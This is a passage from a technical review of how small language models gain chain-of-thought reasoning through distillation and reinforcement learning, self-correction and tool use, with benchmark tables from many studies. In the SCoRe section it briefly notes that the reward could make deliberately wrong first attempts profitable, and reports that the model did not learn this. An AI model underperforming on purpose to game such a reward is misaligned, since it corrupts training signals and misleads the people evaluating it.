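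Training on reasoning traces usually works better than training on answers alone, and Li and colleagues found this on CommonsenseQA even with a 125M-parameter model. But in Ho and colleagues' study, traces barely helped the 6.7B GPT-3 on GSM8K, which was too hard for it under every method, and lowered its score on CommonsenseQA. The two studies that used CommonsenseQA disagree, possibly because Ho and colleagues' teacher model was weaker on that test and so produced fewer correct solutions to learn from.

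Training on a single trace per question can work worse than training on bare answers, as the SVAMP and OpenBookQA rows show, but training on more traces beat bare answers in every row where the researchers tried it. Ho and colleagues used up to 64 traces per question, and Li and colleagues used 30. A word problem usually has several valid solutions, and each can be worded in many ways, so a student trained on only one may learn its wording instead of the method. To find out what makes a good set of traces, Li and colleagues kept only the most varied ones, or only those to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, and compared the results with a random selection of the same size. The random selection also did well, which suggests that the number of traces accounts for much of the effect. The benefit levelled off, with 50 traces per question giving about the same results as 30.

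Ho and colleagues read the teacher's solutions to the date questions and found reasoning errors in 27.6% of those with a correct final answer, but their tests suggested that students can learn something even from these. The students' own reasoning could also be convincing without being correct. Li and colleagues removed the final answers from the reasoning of their 1.3B student and of a GPT-3 model about a hundred times larger, and asked crowdworkers which they preferred. They chose the student's reasoning in 47% of the comparisons, statistically no different from a tie, though the large model was still more accurate on most of the tests.

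What the students learned was also narrow. Magister and colleagues trained the 11B T5 to join the last letters of two words, and then gave it three or four words. It got every one of these wrong, while the prompted PaLM managed 95% with three words and 63% with four. On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on facts about the world, training on PaLM's traces gave 67%, compared with 68% for bare answers. (The text of Magister and colleagues' paper credits the traces with 72%, but its table gives that figure for steps written by people.)

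### Better mathematics at a price

Fu and colleagues got the best GSM8K scores of this period and also measured how much the training weakened their models' other abilities. They trained FlanT5 models on the 130,000 correct solutions described earlier, which came from a teacher with at least 175B parameters. Google had already fine-tuned these versions of T5 on instructions, including some with a chain of thought.

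| FlanT5 student | GSM8K, before → after | BIG-Bench Hard with chain of thought | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3.0% → 13.4% | 25.9% → 0.1% | 24.2% → 3.1% |
| 760M | 6.9% → 20.2% | 30.9% → 0.3% | 30.3% → 6.5% |
| 3B | 13.5% → 22.4% | 35.8% → 0.0% | 39.9% → 3.2% |
| 11B | 16.1% → 27.1% | 41.8% → 0.0% | 47.4% → 19.6% |

The 760M student beat the prompted 137B LaMDA on GSM8K, the kind of problem the student had trained on. LaMDA scored 14.8% there with 180 times as many parameters. LaMDA scored higher on the three other sets of word problems, for example by 47% to 24% on ASDiv. Only the 11B student beat LaMDA on the average of all four sets, by 41% to 36%.

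As the last two columns show, every student lost practically all of its ability to reason in steps on BIG-Bench Hard, and most of its ability to answer those questions directly. Many of the tasks are multiple choice, so a score near zero is well below chance and probably means that the students had stopped giving answers in a usable form. The 3B student's chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard was already zero at the first check, after 10,000 training examples, whereas its mathematics kept improving until about 90,000.

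Fu and colleagues also repeated the training with the original T5 models, which had never been fine-tuned on instructions. When prompted to reason, these models scored 1.8% at 250M, 0.9% at 760M and 0.7% at 3B on the GSM8K validation problems, the flat curve that people had taken as a sign of an emergent ability. After training on the traces, they scored 14.2%, 16.2% and 20.6%, rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Fu and colleagues concluded that chain of thought may not be an emergent ability. Ho and colleagues were more cautious about their own results, pointing out that fine-tuning a small model does not disprove a claim about prompting. Their reading fits the 2022 definition better, since the curve for prompted T5 is still flat. The experiments lowered the smallest scale sufficient for chain of thought by changing the training.

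### Long reasoning traces

The early teachers reasoned in a few sentences, so their students learned to do the same. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a teacher that learned to reason at length. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with GRPO to a 671B model straight after pretraining, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the requested format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check steps and try other approaches. This version, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained another, R1, starting from a few thousand readable examples. On a collection of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, compared with 711 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length.

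DeepSeek then used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on that text alone. It expected reinforcement learning to improve these models further, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
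| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. LiveCodeBench tests programming. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences in that column mean little.

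The 1.5B student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it was far behind in programming and in science, where it scored not much above guessing. Part of its mathematical skill came from training before the distillation. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B students from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already trained specially for mathematics.

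Larger models did better throughout the Qwen series, but the gain on AIME fell from 27 points between 1.5B and 7B to three points between 14B and 32B. The 70B Llama did no better on AIME than the 32B Qwen, so the choice of starting model can matter as much as a doubling in size. DeepSeek also had each student try every problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the 7B student's score from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score in a single attempt, while GPT-4o gained only four points. The 7B student could evidently solve most of the problems, but not reliably on the first try.

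### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In a test by DeepSeek, distilling R1 into a 32B model worked better than training a model of that size directly with reinforcement learning, the method behind R1's own reasoning. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, the 32B Qwen2.5 model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled model. The distilled model also scored higher on GPQA Diamond (62.1% to 55.0%) and LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%).

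Distillation can outperform reinforcement learning with very little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same 32B model on just 920 of R1's traces, all for past AIME problems. The resulting model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025. Three models that other groups had trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems, scored no higher than 50.6% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025. Neither comparison accounts for training R1, a model twenty times larger.

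Below 10B, reinforcement learning without a teacher had mixed results at first. DeepSeek's first experiments, on a 7B model and on a 16B model that uses only part of its network for each token, did not really improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out, so its training text could not have contained such a model's traces. A 7B model can therefore develop long reasoning by trial and error, though this one scored far below the distilled 7B model, which reached 55.5%.

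The two methods work best in sequence. Three results collected in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* started from the same 7B model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (SimpleRL-Zero) | 36.7% |
| Distillation only (DeepSeek) | 55.5% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1-Math) | 69.8% |

Three teams did this work with different data and amounts of compute, so the gaps in scores are only a rough guide. Still, reinforcement learning added 14 points to the distilled 7B model and brought it level with the distilled 14B.

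Reinforcement learning can make a model's existing skill more reliable and also teach it to solve problems that were practically out of its reach. In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026), GRPO raised an 8B model's score from 25.4% to 56.5% on AIME 2024 and from 17.3% to 45.2% on AIME 2025. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 60% to 87%.

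By November 2025, Sina Weibo, the Chinese social media company, had made VibeThinker-1.5B from the 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math, first by distillation from a mixture of solutions and then by reinforcement learning. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it scored higher than the January version of R1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, although R1 has more than 400 times as many parameters. DeepSeek's own 1.5B model, made ten months earlier by distillation from R1 alone, had solved little more than a third as many AIME 2024 problems as R1.

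### The best small models in late 2026

Training has become elaborate, as Weibo's next model shows. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained for programming.

1. *Distillation.* Strong teachers wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded those with a wrong answer, or with code that failed its tests. After a first round on all the data, they trained on hard problems only. They kept a problem for this round if its trace was at least 5,000 tokens long and if VibeThinker-1.5B got it wrong in at least three attempts out of four.
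2. *Reinforcement learning.* The model practised mathematics, then programming, then science. The algorithm is a version of GRPO that gives most weight to problems the model solves about half the time.
3. *Shorter answers.* In a second round of mathematics, shorter correct solutions earned more than longer ones. If a model solves a problem twice, in 10,000 and in 20,000 tokens, the short solution earns 1.2 and the long one 0.8. Wrong answers still earn nothing, and the average reward stays the same.
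4. *Self-distillation.* The researchers collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each subject and fine-tuned a single model on them. They preferred solutions that this model still rated as fairly improbable, because it had more to learn from them.
5. *Instructions.* A last round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow users' requests.

When Weibo trained its 1.5B model with reinforcement learning, it saved compute by cutting answers off at a low token limit at first and raising the limit later. The same schedule damaged the 3B model's long reasoning, and raising the limit afterwards did not fully repair it. Xu and colleagues therefore allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

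VibeThinker-3B scores 94.3% on AIME 2026, level with DeepSeek's 671B V3.2 (94.2%) and above Google's Gemini 3 Pro (91.7%), both flagship models of late 2025. It also scores 80.2% on LiveCodeBench. But AIME scores this close to 100% can no longer separate good models from better ones. The gap is clearer on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge and where VibeThinker-3B scores 70.2%, behind DeepSeek V3.2 (82.4%), Gemini 3 Pro (91.9%) and even Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B (76.2%).

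Such high scores from a small model could mean that it had seen the test problems in training. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, and also tested the model on eight programming contests that the website LeetCode held between late April and the end of May 2026, just before they published. It passed 123 of 128 attempts, with four of its five failures in one contest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 122. This is good evidence that the skill extends to new problems, at least to short ones whose solutions a program can check. The training combined distillation with reinforcement learning throughout, so the final scores cannot be credited to either one alone.

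Distillation alone can now achieve a good deal in very small models. In September 2026 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2 Horizon, a family of six models from 0.9B to 375B parameters, and published their weights, training data and methods (MBZUAI, 2026). It trained the 0.9B model with several teachers, which specialised in mathematics and code, in science, and in following instructions. According to the model's description, *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, it scores 41.7% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 1.0% and the 2B version 34.2%. Alibaba has published little about how it trained these models, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference comes from the teachers.

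Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026) reports that a variant of the 7B K2 Horizon model scores 90.7% on AIME 2025 and 86.3% on AIME 2026. R1 had solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems. After the main training run, the developers trained the K2 Horizon models on longer texts in stages, up to about 524,000 tokens for the 7B, which leaves plenty of room for long reasoning. The 7B model makes poorer use of long texts than the 375B model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the 7B's score on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, falls from 95% on the shortest inputs to 77% on the longest, while the 375B's falls from 98% to 91%.

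Contest mathematics is a narrow test, and developers choose which results to publish. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own evaluations, many of them on multi-step office, programming and science tasks, and combines them into one index. In its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, the 7B K2 Horizon scores 263, slightly above the 31B Gemma 4 at 254 but well below Alibaba's 27B Qwen3.8 at 303. A good 7B model can thus match some models four times its size across a broad range of work, but not the best of them. In the company's *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, the 3.7B K2 Horizon ranks first with 242, followed by the Chinese MiniCPM5-2B with 221 and Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B with 216.

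*DASS* (2026), a study of how AI systems search for equations that fit data, notes that Qwen3.5-9B, released in March 2026, equals or beats the previous generation's 30B reasoning model on GPQA Diamond. For *Think Twice* (2026), the developers of the Metis-1.6 models tested their own and other small open models with the same software. The other models scored between 0% and 73% on AIME 2026, and the highest of these scores came from a 4.2B model, so at this size training matters far more than parameter count.

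The Metis models can also answer with reasoning turned off, which allows the same comparison used for the 2022 table. On AIME 2026, the 10.2B version scores 67.5% when it reasons first and 6.7% when it answers directly. The 2.9B version scores 31% with reasoning and 0% without it.

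## Self-correction in small models

Researchers use "self-correction" to mean three things. A model may give a less biased answer because its prompt asks for one. It may find and repair an error in its own reasoning without help (intrinsic self-correction). Or it may revise its work after outside feedback, such as a failed software test. In early 2023, avoiding bias on request seemed to require 22 billion parameters, but within two years a model with 3.8 billion could do it. Intrinsic self-correction differs because even the largest models of 2023 could not do it.

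### Less biased answers on request

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic assistant models of eight sizes, from 810M to 175B parameters, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. One test, BBQ, has questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The researchers asked each question alone, with a request to avoid stereotypes, and with both the request and a chain of thought about how to follow it. Without the request, larger models were more biased. With the request and the chain of thought, the 175B model's bias score fell by 84%. The researchers concluded that the ability to self-correct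 emerges at 22B.

Large models could also overcorrect. In a test about admission to a law school course, the 175B model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the request and the chain of thought, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

These tests don't require a model to find a mistake, because the request comes with the question, before the model answers. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the result to two other skills, following instructions and knowing what a stereotype is. A 1.3B model had already learned to follow instructions by then, so it is not surprising that the minimum size later fell below 22B.

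Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, used the same kind of prompts on seven open models with between 355M and 70B parameters. Asking for unbiased answers reduced bias in every model of 3.8B or more. It made a 1B model worse, and two GPT-2 models could not answer in the required format. The 3.8B model, Microsoft's Phi-3, was less biased on BBQ than all the Llama 2 models, including the 70B, with or without the request. Liu and colleagues call 3.8B the new threshold, but their models come from four families, and they tested none between 1B and 3.8B. The models also differed in training as well as size, since GPT-2 dates from 2019, before developers fine-tuned models to follow instructions, while Phi-3 had been through safety training.

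The same study suggests that the models were mostly following instructions. When the prompt asked for a biased answer, the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models gave more biased answers on every test. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes that models are not sensitive to the moral content of what they write.

### Large models could not find their own errors

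Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four large models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. They did this twice, without ever telling the models whether their answers were right.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer → after two reviews | CommonsenseQA, first answer → after two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
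| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues found that every score fell when models revised their answers without the answer key. Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K. This gain has little practical use, because someone who already has the answer key doesn't need the model. Reviewing also uses compute that could go to a simpler method. Taking a majority vote over nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model, which also produced nine answers, scored 83.0%.

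*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this, attributing the failures to random sampling and to prompts that hint the answer is wrong. But Huang and colleagues had already turned off random sampling for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and had tried several prompt wordings. A milder prompt reduced Llama 2's loss on GSM8K after one review from 18.5 points to 4, but changing the wording did not turn the losses into gains.

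The ability to self-correct reasoning had not appeared in models of any size, so small models had no teacher model to copy it from. Any small model that corrects its own reasoning has to learn to do so through training.

### How to count corrections

A model that rewrites its answers will turn some wrong ones into right ones by luck, and will spoil some right ones. With n questions, the change in accuracy between first and second answers is

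$$A_2 - A_1 = \frac{(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - (\text{right} \to \text{wrong})}{n}$$

Only the two counts together show whether a model is correcting itself or merely changing its mind. Han, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*, published both. They fine-tuned six models of 6B to 13B on about 15,000 examples in which a model answers, states whether the answer is right, and corrects it if not. The corrections used the answer key, with explanations written by GPT-3.5. To avoid teaching the models to make mistakes, the researchers left the wrong answers out of the training loss. These are the results on 500 OpenBookQA questions:

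| Model | Right at first | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Right at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 185 | +59 | −31 | 213 | +5.6 points |
| CuteGPT-13B | 186 | +78 | −54 | 210 | +4.8 |
| CuteGPT-7B | 126 | +39 | −20 | 145 | +3.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 169 | +5 | −4 | 170 | +0.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 143 | +1 | −0 | 144 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 261 | +0 | −0 | 261 | 0 |

ChatGLM-6B revised 200 answers for a net gain of 28 correct answers. In another 110 cases, revision did not change whether the answer was correct. CuteGPT-7B began at 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing among four options, so changing its answers was unlikely to lower its accuracy much. Llama 2 7B rated 99.6% of its answers as correct, although only 52% were, and almost never revised them. Its first answers were still more accurate than any other model's corrected ones. The three models that hardly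 revised their answers were also the only ones that Han and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the training method, rather than the models, may explain the difference.

Even a change from wrong to right may not be a real correction. A program usually grades the answers, and it marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in the expected form. If the model then repeats the same answer in a readable form, the change is counted as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates such changes from those in which both answers were readable. In models of up to 12B parameters, repaired or broken formats accounted for most of the apparent effect of self-correction, and the remaining effect was small. Han and colleagues also extracted answers by matching text, so some of their corrections may only be changes in format.

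A small model may correct a higher share of its errors than a stronger model just because its errors are easier to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that this is because a strong model already avoids shallow errors, and the ones it still makes are harder to fix.

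### Training on corrected attempts

Training a small model on a large model's self-corrections can make it worse, because the two models make different mistakes. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tried this with a 7B LLaMA that had already trained on correct solutions, and its scores fell on all four tasks. The 7B model often slipped when copying an expression from one line to the next, while the teacher, OpenAI's 175B Codex, made subtler errors such as losing a minus sign, so the student was learning to fix errors it seldom made.

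Their own method, TriPosT, starts from the student's mistakes:

1. The small model attempts a question.
2. A large model or a short program points out the first wrong step.
3. Codex rewrites the solution from that step on, and leaves the earlier steps alone.
4. The researchers discard corrections that fail, mix the rest with correct solutions, and train the small model on the result. They go through the whole cycle three times.

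| Task | Trained on correct solutions | Then on Codex's self-corrections | TriPosT | Of which after a correction | TriPosT with fewer corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 16.8% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 1.7% | 24.3% |
| Word sorting | 28.5% | 19.3% | 29.8% | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| Date understanding | 29.9% | 24.7% | 37.0% | 3.3% | 68.8% |
| Logical deduction | 45.8% | 41.7% | 48.4% | 8.9% | 57.0% |

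TriPosT beat the other two methods on every task, by up to 7.1 points over training on correct solutions. But most of the right answers came at the first attempt. For the version in the last column, the researchers kept more of the student's correct attempts in the data, so corrections made up a smaller share. That model almost stopped revising its answers, and it scored higher on all four tasks. When corrections made up 70% of the data instead, the model tried to correct 59% of its answers on logical deduction, and its score was no better than before TriPosT. Training on corrected mistakes thus helped the 7B model, but mostly by teaching it to solve the problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that writing useful feedback may be harder to learn than answering correctly in the first place.

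Artificial errors are less useful than a model's own errors for teaching self-correction. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into correct reasoning and trained several models to notice and fix them. This did not significantly help the models correct themselves, even on simple tasks. Some models noticed their own errors but repeated them in the correction.

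### Reinforcement learning on a model's own corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, got clearer results with a method called SCoRe, which needs no larger model. They worked at Google DeepMind with two Gemini models, whose sizes Google has not published, so this is not direct evidence about small models. The model attempts a problem, reads a prompt saying that there might be an error, and tries again. Here are the results of Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, as percentages of all problems:

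| Training | First attempt | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right solutions | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning had two problems. One, shown in the third row, was what Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse, in which the model learned to leave its answer unchanged. The other was the mismatch that Yu and colleagues had found. In a programming experiment, a fine-tuned model repaired 59.8% of the programs that another model had written, and SCoRe repaired 60.6%. When the models corrected their own programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points between the first and second attempts, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2 points.

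Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model practises on its own current mistakes. It doesn't prevent collapse, since a model that gets the answer right at once and then leaves it alone earns as much as one that corrects itself. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

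$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

with α preferably above 1. Suppose α is 2. Two right attempts earn 2, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3, and a right attempt followed by a wrong one loses 1. On paper this makes it profitable to get the first attempt wrong on purpose. The model evidently did not learn to do so, since its first attempts improved by more than seven points. Without the bonus, the gain from first to second attempt was 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

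SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. About 14.4 points of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. However, SCoRe still beats plain voting when both use the same number of solutions, the comparison Huang and colleagues proposed. With 32 solutions per problem, plain voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of them for corrections before voting raised it by 10.5.

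Small models can also improve by training on data they generate, without reinforcement learning, at least on simpler tasks. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned small models on corrections the models had written themselves and reported significant gains in question answering.

### The "aha moment" and where it came from

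In January 2025 DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, when the model began to reconsider what it had written, apparently without being trained to do so. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark this behaviour. Unlike the second attempts above, these corrections happen in the middle of a single answer. The distilled R1 models learned this behaviour along with the rest of R1's reasoning.

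*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning had created the behaviour. It found that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" when tested on 500 mathematics questions. The habit may have come from the model's training text, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, included a good deal of mathematical reasoning and web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If it came from those web pages, the "aha moment" was partly an accidental distillation.

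Reinforcement learning made phrases that signal self-correction more frequent, but R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained them. The phrases may still be useful, since a model may well produce them more often on harder questions. Counting them can also miss self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which the model learned elaborate self-correction without using such phrases.

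Some researchers still credit reinforcement learning for self-correction. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) shows an 8B Llama checking its steps and backtracking after training with only reinforcement learning, although Meta had already fine-tuned that model to follow instructions. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through earlier stages of training and supports the sceptics. It points out that a recent report of self-verification emerging in a model of about a trillion parameters omits how often the base model already did this.

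In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low accuracy, but after training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

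Before the training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. So the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Solutions filled with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help.
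- Solutions with the right habits and a wrong final answer worked as well as correct ones.
- Llama also caught up after further training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that a 32B Qwen model had selected and rewritten to show the habits. Similar text without them made little difference.

Even the 70B Llama 3.1 seldom backtracked, so size was not the obstacle. A small amount of targeted data made the habits frequent enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. These results come from one number game, however, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to require different habits.

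### Judging, repairing and outside feedback

Self-correction requires a model to detect a wrong answer and then produce a better one. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained these two skills separately in a 7B Gemma and a 13B Llama 2. To teach repair, they had each model compare its own wrong solutions with right ones and write critiques. They kept only the critiques that the model could use to reach the right answer, which left 4,623 of Gemma's 52,669. To teach detection, they trained a copy of the model to predict whether a solution was right.

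Gemma 7B answered 36.3% of GSM8K problems correctly on its first attempt. With the same model making the repairs, the score rose to 36.7% when Gemma's own verifier chose which answers to revise, 42.5% when GPT-4 chose, and 47.4% when the answer key was used to choose. Gemma's verifier flagged 28% of the solutions, while GPT-4 flagged 63%, close to the 64% that were wrong. The 7B model had learned to repair answers but not to identify which ones needed repair. Using GPT-4 as the verifier is an awkward remedy because a model that can judge a school mathematics problem can usually solve it.

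Results from 2026 suggest that models judged solutions poorly partly because they had too little training in it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training in verification helped even small models judge both their own and other models' solutions much more accurately. They also recovered better when the researchers planted errors early in a solution. Training the models only to solve problems did little to improve their judgment and sometimes made it worse.

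Without special training, small models are also poor at correcting their errors. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models their own wrong solution and the correct answer, had them write a hint, and asked the question again with the hint included. Accuracy rose by only 4.4%, even though the models revised only wrong answers and so could not make any right answers wrong. The hints that led to a correction differed little in meaning from those that did not.

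Feedback is easy to get in programming because a computer can run the code and report what failed. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) gave several very small models up to ten rounds of this feedback. A 1.5B model trained for programming used the error reports to repair its code, but models of 360M and 0.5B gained almost nothing, because error reports help only a model that can already write a partly correct program.

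## Tool use in small models

Researchers ran the program whose error reports helped a 1.5B model repair its code. In tool use, the model itself decides when to run a program and which one to run, such as a calculator, a search engine or a company's booking system. In 2022 small models seemed to lack this skill too. By 2024 a 1.1B model could plan calls to a fixed set of 16 functions about as well as GPT-4-Turbo. By 2026 a 4B model came within six points of the large models of late 2025 on one test of longer tasks, though small models still do badly on others.

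### What a tool call involves

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, give a short example. Partway through the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", their model writes a call to a calculator:

`Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29`

It then finishes the sentence with "29%) passed the test". The model writes only the part before the arrow. Ordinary software then stops the model, does the division and inserts the result, and the model continues. Van Duijn and colleagues call the software around a model the *harness*. When a model works as an agent, on a task with many steps, the harness repeats this cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result.

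Even this small call takes several skills. The model has to identify where a calculation is needed, choose the calculator over the other tools, enter the right two numbers in the right order with valid syntax, and convert 0.29 to 29%. A call can also be valid but useless, as when the model proposed dividing 85 by 23 in a text about "85 patients (23%)".

In longer tasks, the model must also decide what to do next. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) sorts the common benchmarks by what they require. In the simplest part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the model gets one function and only has to fill in its inputs. Other parts require it to choose between functions or make several independent calls. The NESTful benchmark has calls that depend on the results of earlier ones.

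### The evidence that it needed scale

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted Google's PaLM models to repeatedly write a thought, take an action and receive its result. The models could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or give the final answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, they compared ReAct with prompting for the answer alone, for a chain of thought, and for actions without thoughts. The 540B model scored 27.4% with ReAct and 29.4% with a chain of thought. At 8B and 62B, ReAct was the worst of the four methods.

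Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8B and 62B models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer. ReAct became the best of the four methods at both sizes. The fine-tuned 8B model beat the 62B model under every kind of prompting, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat the 540B one. Fine-tuning on bare answers or chains of thought worked much less well, which they attributed to the models memorising facts instead of learning how to look them up.

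This was one experiment on one dataset, and *FireAct* (2023), which extended it by distilling a strong model's runs into smaller ones, calls it preliminary. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success in a text-based household game depended mostly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test task. If the same holds for HotpotQA, the poor prompted scores at 8B and 62B may reflect difficulty learning from examples in a prompt more than difficulty using tools.

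The *Toolformer* experiment put the threshold far lower. It needed no teacher. GPT-J, an open 6.7B model, read a large body of web text and proposed places for calls to five tools. The researchers ran the calls and kept those that made the words after them easier to predict:

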